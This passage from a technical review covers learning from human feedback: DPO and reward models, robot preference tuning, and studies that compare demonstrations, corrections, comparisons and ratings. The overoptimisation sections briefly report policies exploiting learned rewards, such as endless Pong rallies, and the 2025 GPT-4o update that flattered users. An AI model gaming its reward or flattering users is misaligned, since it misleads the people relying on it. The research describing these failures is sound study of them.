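Christiano and colleagues had used a simpler rule. They trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, perhaps because people can also find those clips confusing.

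People can choose the comparisons too. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) show the user a map of all the robot's recorded behaviour, with similar clips close together. The user selects two groups of clips and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. Experts gave 87% more preferences this way than with ordinary pairs. In simulations of six robot tasks, the final policies earned 69% more reward. However, the preferences from a single group judgement are not independent, because one clip in the wrong group may make several of the resulting pairs wrong.

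### Why the recorded pairs have to cover the alternatives

When designers train on a fixed set of old comparisons, as they normally do with DPO, they can't choose informative pairs. What the policy learns then depends on which responses the set contains.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and C is nonsense. People preferred A to B, and nobody compared either of them with C. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO can't distinguish between the following two policies, because A is 20 times as probable as B in both.

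| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average log ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 65% | 3.25% | 31.75% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Broken policy | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 0.05 | 1.49 |

Reinforcement learning with a reward model calculates the last column from the policy's own responses. If the policy drifts towards C, it starts to generate C and is penalised. DPO uses only A and B, so it doesn't detect the drift.

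In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 proof that methods like DPO therefore need comparisons covering a wider range of responses. But they doubt that this fully explains why DPO often does worse, because adding the missing penalty to DPO only narrows the gap, and some methods with no reference policy do well.

A reward model can also score C wrongly, since its training data contains no judgement of C either. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such responses, but only helps if the reference policy rarely produces them.

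### Why a separate reward model can help at all

A reward model contains no information that wasn't in the comparisons, and the policy's own responses add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model first leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scoring functions and training finds the optimum.

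In experiments, they trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons. One version used ordinary DPO. In the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both versions took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with new summaries scored roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher across the amounts of human data they tested. Training with the reward model even improved a policy that had already finished DPO on the same comparisons.

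Their explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn a good rule from too few comparisons to determine the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well under such simple rules.

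Other explanations predicted results that didn't appear:

- If extra samples merely made training easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped. It made almost no difference.
- If the reward model's advantage were that it can use more varied data, the advantage should have disappeared with a narrow dataset. When all the comparisons came from one model, the reward model still improved a policy trained with DPO.

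If their explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when writing is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, new samples improved the result by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the preferences with a score that counts the words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human summary. Judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

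These experiments support the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement of any kind, and all of the tests concern summarisation. GPT-4o was the judge in the other main experiments, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer. However, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed simpler than writing them.

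### Human preferences in language-model training since 2025

Human comparisons were central to InstructGPT, but by 2025 developers were also using automatic checks and judgements by other models. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity, or whether a response suits the request.

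DeepSeek's recipe for its reasoning model R1, which Guo and colleagues described in 2025, used programs to check answers to reasoning problems and reward models to score the helpfulness and safety of general responses. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model. This feedback is simulated, although the judging model may have learned its standards partly from human data.

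The companies behind the most capable models of 2026 publish little about how many human comparisons they collect, so we can't tell how much their models' behaviour depends on those comparisons. Automatic checks cover only part of what users ask for, so the success of reasoning models trained with them is not evidence that human preferences are unnecessary.

### Preference tuning for robot policies

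Preferences can also improve a robot policy that has first learned from demonstrations. The policy attempts the task, a person or an automated judge compares short segments of the attempts, and training makes the actions in the preferred segments more probable relative to a reference policy. The loss resembles DPO's but sums the log ratios over the steps of each segment. A diffusion policy has no simple formula for the probability of an action, so the algorithm instead compares how accurately the new policy and the reference policy remove noise from the action.

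Getting people to compare thousands of segments is expensive. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, generate the comparisons automatically. Their method, PGPG, matches the camera images of each attempt with images from a small set of human demonstrations. An attempt gets a high progress score only if it has passed through the demonstration's stages in the right order. The method then prefers the segment in which progress rose more:

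$$R(\text{segment}) = p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}}.$$

Suppose a robot stands still for ten steps with a progress score of 0.8 in one segment, while in another its score rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Adding up the scores at each step would favour the first segment. Measuring the change in score would favour the second, because the change is 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second. In a simulated cube-lifting test, the policy succeeded 32% of the time after training on sums and 97% after training on changes.

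Each segment counts as good if it matches any of the demonstrations, so the robot can follow one person's approach at first and switch to another's later. The method also discards pairs with nearly equal scores. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer but more accurate labels, and a moderate cut-off produced the best policy.

On three simulated tasks, PGPG raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 44% to 97% at lifting a cube, from 43% to 89% at moving a can, and from 39% to 72% at placing a nut on a peg. These tests used about 120 demonstrations and 500 of the policy's own attempts per task. Luu and colleagues also tuned GR00T N1.7, a pretrained vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, on ten longer tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 attempts per task. The table shows the average across the ten tasks and the results for three of them.

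| Simulated task | Before tuning | Cloning demonstrations and successful attempts | PGPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 50.5% | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| Put soup and tomato sauce in a basket | 18.0% | 37.3% | 64.7% |
| Put a book in the back of a caddy | 53.3% | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Put two moka pots on a stove | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The cloning baseline had the simulator's success labels, and PGPG didn't. PGPG's advantage probably comes from also using failures, as RECAP does, since only 75 of the 200 attempts succeeded. But none of the 20 moka pot attempts succeeded, and PGPG didn't solve that task.

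All the tests were in simulation, and no person gave a preference. The labels are based on how closely an attempt follows the progress of the demonstrations, so they can't rank a better method higher if none of the demonstrators used it. Luu and colleagues also expect problems when objects are hidden from the camera or the robot has to undo a step before it can continue. A human judge might recognise that undoing the step is a good move, even though it looks like lost progress.

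### When the reward model learns the wrong feature

A reward model, like a cloned policy, can rely on a misleading cue. If the attempts that got closer to the mug nearly always got closer to the blue bowl too, a reward model based only on distance to the bowl will predict people's choices well, but a policy that maximises its reward will go to the bowl.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with low error on new comparisons led to policies that did badly in simulated robot tasks with simulated preferences. The problem was worse when irrelevant features correlated with the preferences, when the answers were noisy, or when information was missing from the model's inputs. Optimising the learned reward also took the policy into situations unlike those in the comparisons, and in these new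 situations the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

The obvious test is therefore to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does, rather than only measure how well the reward model predicts choices. New comparisons of that policy's attempts can then correct the mistake. If the arm goes to the bowl, people will prefer the rare attempts that reach for the mug, and the two features will no longer predict the same preferences.

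### Optimising the reward model too hard

Even a mostly accurate reward model becomes unreliable if optimisation favours the responses it overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. If we sample ten responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a worthless one is about 1%. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 responses and 63% with 1,000.

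Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure in 2017 when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies. To remedy this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. A large reward model took the place of people, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, its score under the smaller model kept rising, while its score under the large one rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the true score with

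$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the average log ratio between the policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score. The penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps $d$ small, but in these experiments it worked about as well as stopping earlier. Combining several reward models also reduces the problem, because a bad response then has to get a high score from all of them, but it doesn't help with mistakes they share.

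User feedback can cause a similar failure when it only partly measures quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Users rated single responses, but a reward model trained on comparisons could learn the same bias if people tend to choose the response that agrees with them, and more comparisons from the same people wouldn't remove it.

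### Judging where an attempt is heading

The usual model of human preferences in robot learning assumes that people compare the total reward in each of two clips. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider what each clip makes possible afterwards.

Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step until the mug is on the shelf, and two ten-step clips each start with the arm 30 steps from finishing. By the end, the arm is 20 steps from finishing in one clip and 35 in the other. Both clips total −10 points, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the arm made progress.

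Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which is how much worse a clip is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting state:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Here $V^*$ is the best return available from a state, and the formula assumes that actions have predictable results. The clip that made progress has a regret of $-30 - (-10 - 20) = 0$, and the other has a regret of $-30 - (-10 - 35) = 15$. In a grid-world delivery game, this model predicted real human preferences better than accumulated reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies closer to what people preferred.

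The human answers in Enduro fit this account, since people rewarded progress towards passing a car before the game gave any points for it. A learner that mistakes such answers for accumulated reward can still do well, because rewarding progress often makes learning easier. But the reward it learns may become wrong when the environment changes. For example, if someone blocks the arm's usual path, a movement that used to bring the mug closer to the shelf may lead to a dead end.

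Calculating regret requires $V^*$, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Contrastive preference learning, which PGPG adapts, avoids this calculation by using the log probability of an action under the policy to measure how good the action is, taking into account what can follow. Training on preferences then adjusts the policy directly, without first estimating a reward or the value of each state.

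## Experiments that compare several forms of feedback

Many of the experiments described so far compare learning algorithms while keeping the feedback much the same. The HIL-SERL tests, for example, gave two algorithms similar demonstrations and corrections. Fewer experiments compare forms of feedback, and those comparisons are rarely fair to each form.

### Equal time, an equal start and real mistakes

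A fair comparison should give each form of feedback the same amount of people's time, since that time is usually limited. Most studies instead give each form the same number of inputs. The table uses invented times for the mug task to show how much this matters.

| Form | Seconds per input | Inputs in 30 minutes | Minutes for 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Comparison of two clips | 25 | 72 | 21 |
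| Correction | 20 | 90 | 17 |
| Rating of one clip | 12 | 150 | 10 |

With 50 inputs of each form, the demonstrators work five times as long as the raters. The measure of working time should also include the time people spend learning the controls and waiting for the robot.

Experiments should also test each form of feedback on the same starting policy. If a robot arm can't yet grasp anything, both clips in a comparison will probably show failures, and a demonstration will be far more useful. If the arm already succeeds most of the time, one more demonstration may add little.

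Finally, the feedback should include the mistakes that people make. A program that knows the true reward can give perfect demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, but a person may judge a grasp correctly and still be unable to perform it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that which form of feedback is most informative can depend on how reliable the person is.

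### Six forms generated by a program

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* made the broadest comparison, testing six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with robots that walk, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with cars. For each form and environment, a program rather than people generated 10,000 pieces of feedback on behaviour of varying quality.

| Form | What the program supplied | What the reward model learned to do |
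|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for up to 50 steps | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Which of two segments earned more reward | Score that segment higher |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert policy | Score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's segment from the same state as a worse one | Score it above the original |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | Predict that average |
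| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters had the higher average reward | Score that cluster higher |

The researchers trained a policy on each reward model by reinforcement learning and repeated the experiment with five sets of feedback. The two descriptive forms generally led to the best policies, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a simulated robot has to swim forwards. In three environments, some forms produced policies as good as the expert. In others, including Swimmer and Ant (a four-legged walker), the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward.

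Descriptions probably did well because they nearly gave the learner the true reward. Each description assigned a number to a particular kind of step, whereas a rating left the learner to work out which of 50 steps accounted for the score. A person would find it very hard to assign accurate numbers to 10,000 combinations of joint positions and movements, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect in practice.

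The same number of labels can also take very different amounts of effort. A person would need about 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at five seconds each, but 83 hours to give 10,000 descriptions at 30 seconds each. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, every form did worse, but comparisons declined relatively little, while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. This test may be unfair to descriptions, because the program removed some of the 10,000 clusters instead of grouping the data into fewer, larger ones.

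A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies did badly. In Humanoid, a two-legged walker, policies performed nearly as well as the expert despite lower correlations. To see how this can happen, suppose three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0. A model that scores them 9, 10 and 0 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward but selects the second-best action, while one that scores them 1, 0 and 0 selects the best action with a correlation of only 0.58. Studies that measure only how well the learned reward matches the true one can therefore rank forms of feedback wrongly.

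### What noise and mixing did

The researchers also tested imperfect feedback by adding random noise to the rewards behind the ratings, comparisons and descriptions. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. The policies were often surprisingly robust to the noise, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise keeps a reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that are almost equal.

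This noise is a rough substitute for human error. It mostly reverses comparisons between segments of similar quality, so it doesn't represent mistakes such as misunderstanding the task or pressing the wrong button. For demonstrations, the program altered the states and actions after recording them, so errors couldn't compound as a person's would. The researchers also applied a comparable level of noise to every form of feedback, which assumes that people are about equally reliable at giving each one.

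Averaging the predictions of the six reward models worked as well as the best single form of feedback in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. In Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single form, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to predictions with lower estimated uncertainty didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were a poor measure of accuracy.

In an earlier HalfCheetah test with simplified feedback, every pair of feedback forms without corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections were the weakest form in that test, and removing them from groups of three also helped considerably. A plain average gives a bad reward model as much influence as a good one, so adding a form of feedback can make the policy worse.

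### How much of each form to mix

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, mixed the feedback before training instead of averaging separate models. Their method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model on preferences, good demonstrations and bad demonstrations. It turns the demonstrations into rankings:

$$\text{bad demonstration} \;<\; \text{the policy's own attempt} \;<\; \text{good demonstration}.$$

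For example, if the arm is learning to place a mug, the reward model has to score a person's successful attempt above the arm's attempts, and a person's deliberate failure below them. This ranking is wrong if an untrained policy does as badly as the bad demonstrations, or if a policy surpasses its teacher but still gets a lower score. The first problem arose in Cliff Walking, where early attempts often fell off the cliff, so the researchers stopped ranking those attempts above the bad demonstrations.

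To decide how much feedback to use, the researchers first found how many preferences, or how many good demonstrations, were enough on their own for moderate performance. A mixture then received a share of each amount. For example, if either 1,000 preferences or ten demonstrations had been enough, an equal mixture would have had 500 preferences and five demonstrations. This is more sensible than comparing 1,000 preferences with 1,000 demonstrations, but the researchers chose the amounts based on performance, not human effort.

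| Simulated environment | Best feedback |
|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | Preferences and good demonstrations |
| Lunar Lander | Good demonstrations only |
| Ant | Good demonstrations only |
| Cliff Walking | Preferences, good and bad demonstrations |

Programs generated all the feedback, and the researchers repeated each test 16 times. Brown and colleagues call the results somewhat mixed and noisy, but combining preferences with good demonstrations did consistently well. The experiment supports using both forms, but it doesn't show how much of each to collect, because they didn't test a range of proportions.

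LEOPARD also did better in all four environments than the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and then fine-tuning the reward model on preferences. One likely reason is that LEOPARD keeps using the demonstrations throughout training, whereas fine-tuning on preferences can erase what was learned from them. LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the other method couldn't use.

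### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

Even if a learner trains on demonstrations and comparisons together, it may help to collect one before the other. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, prove that demonstrations should come first when the robot can choose its own comparison questions. A demonstration gives the robot a rough idea of the reward, which it can use to choose those questions.

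In simulations of four tasks, starting with a demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than adding it after the comparisons. Including a demonstration at all mattered more than its timing. In a separate set of simulations, the reward learned from one demonstration followed by ten comparisons was as accurate as the reward learned from many more comparisons without a demonstration.

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
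|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot's arm | 10 | 20 |

Using three demonstrations instead of one improved the results for landing, improved them only at first for driving, and made them worse for the arm. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, because good demonstrations are much harder to produce for the arm.

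The researchers then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its gripper low. None had used the system before, and six had some experience with robotics. Each person taught the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation and showed the participants three attempts by the real robot in a changed scene.

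People judged that the robot did the task significantly better after the mixed feedback, and they significantly preferred that system. They didn't find it significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled to control the arm. One reason was that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions. One participant also found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

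The robot trained on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. The learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and in one test scene the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training. More varied training scenes might have prevented this.

The study is good evidence that comparisons can correct a reward learned from clumsy demonstrations. But one system received 16 inputs and the other received five, so the study doesn't show which form of feedback is the better use of a person's time. A system with five demonstrations in five different scenes would have been a stronger baseline.

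### Demonstrations, corrections and preferences together

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, kept the number of inputs equal. They had 15 people teach a robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Five people taught it to carry a cup close to a table, five taught it to stay away from a person, and five taught it to scoop and pour with a cup. Each person used four methods in varying order and gave six inputs to each:

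| Method | Demonstrations | Corrections | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The researchers' method | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The method trains a reward model to score the person's input above slightly altered versions of the same movement. It then calculates a high-reward trajectory directly, without the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

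On two tasks, the robot's final trajectory was significantly closer to the ideal one with the researchers' method than with inverse reinforcement learning or the Atari method. On the task of staying away from a person, it was significantly closer than with either of these or behaviour cloning. People also rated the researchers' method as the best learner, but they didn't significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning, and they found no method significantly easier than the others.

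Teaching took about ten minutes with Mehta and Losey's method or behaviour cloning, and more than 15 minutes with the other two methods because of the extra time spent computing a policy. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may have influenced which methods people preferred.

The user study changed both the algorithm and the feedback, so it can't show which of them made the difference. A simulation with a single algorithm gives better evidence, and in it, combining all three forms of feedback worked significantly better than using any one or two of them.

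In the same simulation, corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot updated its reward, but gave each correction after seeing what the robot had learned. The advantage may therefore come more from responding to the current policy, as in DAgger, than from the form of the feedback.

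Using one algorithm for every form of feedback can also favour some forms over others. With demonstrations alone, behaviour cloning did better than the researchers' method, so a comparison that used only their method would make demonstrations look less useful than they can be.

The participants' choices also depended on how much the robot had learned. With the two methods that used only demonstrations, they could have corrected part of a movement instead of demonstrating all of it. But after two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from doing the task that they chose to keep giving full demonstrations.

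### Letting the learner choose the form

A learner could request whichever form would help most at the moment, as Jeon and colleagues suggested. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, tested this with demonstrations, corrections, pairwise preferences and binary critiques. The algorithm also takes the cost of each form into account, and requests the one with the highest value of

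$$\frac{\text{expected information}}{\log(\text{cost})}.$$

Callaghan assumed costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary critique. The algorithm divides information by the logarithm of the cost, which makes these differences much smaller. A demonstration costs four times as much as a binary critique but needs to provide only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. If all the costs were ten times as high, it would need only 1.35 times as much. The choice therefore depends on the unit of cost, which would not happen if the algorithm divided by the cost itself.

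When the algorithm ignored the costs of feedback, it typically requested one demonstration and then switched to preferences. In a task where demonstrations were not available, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then preferences. When it took costs into account, it also requested many binary critiques. Over 20 questions in four simulated tasks, it learned better on average than methods using any single form of feedback, and better than a method using a fixed sequence of three demonstrations followed by preferences.

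The advantage was clearest when every attempt had to start from the same state. A perfect demonstrator who starts from the same state does nearly the same thing every time, so a second demonstration adds little. When the starting state varied, demonstrations stayed informative for longer.

In later simulations, choosing among the forms of feedback was no better than using demonstrations alone. The task was to arrange toppings on a pizza. The table shows how closely the learner's final arrangement matched the ideal one, with 1 being a perfect match. In each row, the simulated person and the learner described the goal in the same way.

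| How they described the goal | Corrections | Binary critiques | Demonstrations | Preferences | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each feature | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Importance of values on a fixed grid | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Importance and desired value of each feature | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The simulated person gave almost perfect demonstrations, which favoured that form of feedback. Corrections were at a disadvantage because the person could move the toppings but not add or remove any. Callaghan warns against concluding that robots should request only demonstrations, since the results don't account for people's effort or frustration.

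Eleven people then taught the learner the pizza task and a spacecraft landing task, giving ten inputs per session. The learner chose the form of each input. It learned the pizza task well, but in the landing task one version improved quickly and then got worse, mainly while it was requesting preferences. Callaghan suspects that people's answers to the preference questions were hard to learn from.

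The user study compared two ways of representing the reward. No group used a single form of feedback, so the study can't show whether choosing among forms helps real people. The learner's choice of form can be sensitive to which landings are available. In the landing simulations, the learner almost always requested demonstrations. Generating new landings took minutes, so for the user study Callaghan gave the learner a fixed set of 2,200, and it requested a wider range of forms. Simulations with the same fixed set produced a similar pattern.

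### Writing samples and Minecraft

For language models, a few demonstrations can provide many comparisons. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) present DITTO, which adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. Like LEOPARD, it assumes that the person's example is better than anything the model has written so far. If someone supplies five emails and the model writes ten responses to each prompt, the algorithm has 50 pairs to learn from, and the person doesn't have to compare anything. Because all 50 pairs depend on the same five emails, they contain much less information than 50 separate human judgements.

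In tests on news articles, emails and blog posts, and in a study with 16 people, DITTO's win rate averaged 19 percentage points higher than those of alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and showing the model examples in its prompt. This result supports turning demonstrations into comparisons, but it doesn't measure how many human preferences a demonstration can replace.

A person's own emails are unusually convenient demonstrations because the person may already have written them for another purpose. InstructGPT had to serve many people with different requests, so OpenAI had to collect demonstrations specifically to train it.

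The MineRL BASALT competitions let entrants choose their own form of feedback. The 2021 competition had four Minecraft tasks, such as finding a cave or building a house in the style of a village. The organisers described the tasks in words, with no reward function, and people judged the results. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different approaches and performed similarly overall, but did well on different tasks.

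The first-placed team trained a policy to move around the world using human demonstrations, and used further human labels to train a classifier that recognised what was on the screen. A program based on the team's knowledge of the tasks decided what to do next. The competition shows that more than one approach can work, but it can't separate the value of the feedback from that of the programming. The organisers also supplied the demonstrations, whereas entrants had to collect any other feedback themselves.

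### The studies side by side

| Study | Forms compared | Source of feedback | What was equal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | Six forms | Program | 10,000 inputs per form | Descriptive forms were generally best |
| Brown and colleagues | Preferences, good and bad demonstrations | Program | Share of a budget set by performance | No mixture was best everywhere |
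| Bıyık and colleagues, user study | Five demonstrations, or one and 15 comparisons | 15 people | Task and test scenes | The mixture did better and felt no easier |
| Mehta and Losey, user study | Demonstrations, with or without other forms | 15 people | Six inputs per method | Three forms together did best |
| Callaghan, first simulations | Four forms, alone or chosen by the learner | Program | 20 questions | Choosing was best on average |
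| Callaghan, user study | Learner's choice of four forms | 11 people | Ten inputs per session | No test of a single form |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Ways of using a few demonstrations | People's writing | Number of demonstrations | DITTO beat ordinary fine-tuning |
| BASALT 2021 | Entrants' choice | People | Tasks and judging | Different approaches did similarly well |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations and comparisons, among others | Programs and people | Reliability, in one comparison | The best form depended on reliability |
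| Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* | Star ratings or pairwise comparisons | People | Robot and task | Comparisons led to faster learning |

None of the three user studies with known numbers of inputs gave each form the same amount of human time.

### When comparing is easier

Researchers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be easier for people to give. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık argues that people often find it easier to choose between two movements than to guide a robot through the task. However, comparisons require many rounds of questions, which can be impractical.

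The user studies offer little evidence that people find comparing easier. Participants reported no significant difference in ease between five demonstrations and a mixture that included 15 comparisons, or between the four methods that Mehta and Losey tested. However, each study had only 15 participants, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, and neither study tested comparisons alone.

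Hindemith and colleagues tested comparisons against ratings more directly. People taught a real robot to play cup-and-ball, swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. One system asked for a star rating after each attempt, and the other asked which of two attempts was better. The robot learned faster from comparisons, but people's experience of the two systems didn't differ significantly. The systems also used different optimisation algorithms, but a follow-up study attributed the difference in learning to how well people performed as teachers, which suggests that the algorithms weren't the main cause.

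A rating from 1 to 10 can contain up to 3.3 bits of information, while a comparison between two attempts contains at most one. However, a rater has to use the scale consistently, and a comparison doesn't require a fixed scale. Someone might give a 3 to the first attempt that touches a cup, then a 2 to a similar attempt later because they have come to expect more, much as people did when training a virtual dog in a study by MacGlashan and colleagues.

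Comparing is also hard when the two attempts are nearly the same. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question divides the possible speeds in half, so it looks efficient, but few people could answer it. Their remedy is to choose questions by their expected information,

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big],$$

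where $p_w$ is the probability that the person would choose the first option if their reward had weights $w$, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is low when the person would be sure of it.

If the question compares 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, the person is almost equally likely to give either answer, whatever speed they prefer, so the expected information is about $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If it compares 20 and 30 miles per hour, the learner assigns each answer a probability of 50%, but the person would give the answer that matches their preference 95% of the time. The expected information is then $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits.

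An older method chooses the question that should rule out the most possible rewards. If people have to pick one of the options, this method can rate showing the same clip twice as an ideal question. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with a method that chooses questions for their expected information, testing both with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with the real robot. People rated the questions chosen for expected information as significantly easier in all three tasks. With these questions, they also said significantly less often in the simulated tasks that they couldn't tell the options apart.

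The time people need to give feedback depends on how much they have to watch. Comparing the very short clips that Christiano and colleagues used took only a few seconds. But if a robot needs 30 seconds to place a mug, watching two attempts takes a minute, which may be longer than giving a demonstration takes. Bıyık reports that learning from comments in ordinary language was almost twice as fast as learning from pairwise comparisons, because people had to watch only one attempt. They could also choose which aspect of the behaviour to comment on.

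The difficulty of giving a demonstration can depend on how the person controls the robot. Someone can guide a robot arm through a simple movement by hand but may struggle to steer its seven joints from a keyboard. Even a skilled demonstration may not show the behaviour the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves.

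Which form is most informative also depends on how reliable the feedback is. Suppose a robot has 100 possible routes. The best has a reward of 1, the rest have 0, and the learner has narrowed the best route down to two candidates. The table compares one demonstration with one comparison of those two routes, using the model of noisy choices from reward-rational choice.

| Reliability $\beta$ | Person demonstrates the best route | Person picks the best of the two | Information in the demonstration | Information in the comparison |
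|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.006 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% | 0.99 bits | 1.00 bits |

A reliable person can answer the question equally well with a demonstration or a comparison. An unreliable demonstrator usually takes one of the other 98 routes, so the learner learns nothing about the two that matter. In that case, a comparison is about 27 times as informative. Ghosal and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their experiments, where comparisons became more informative than demonstrations when people acted very suboptimally, even with the same $\beta$ for both.

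A learner that assumes the wrong reliability can therefore request the wrong form. With an assumed $\beta$ of 10, it would rate the two forms as about equally informative and might choose whichever was easier to collect. It would also give the answer too much weight. If the true $\beta$ is 1, the person picks the wrong route 27% of the time, and each time they do, the learner would assign a 99.995% probability to that route being the best.

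Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's reliability can seriously damage the learned reward. Estimating $\beta$ from human data for each form of feedback improved the results, even when people's mistakes were systematic and didn't fit the model. Callaghan's algorithm used one $\beta$ for all four forms, and Callaghan suggests separate values for future work. Researchers can estimate these values by giving people a known goal and counting the mistakes they make with each form. They could have done this in the pizza study, which already gave each participant a target arrangement.
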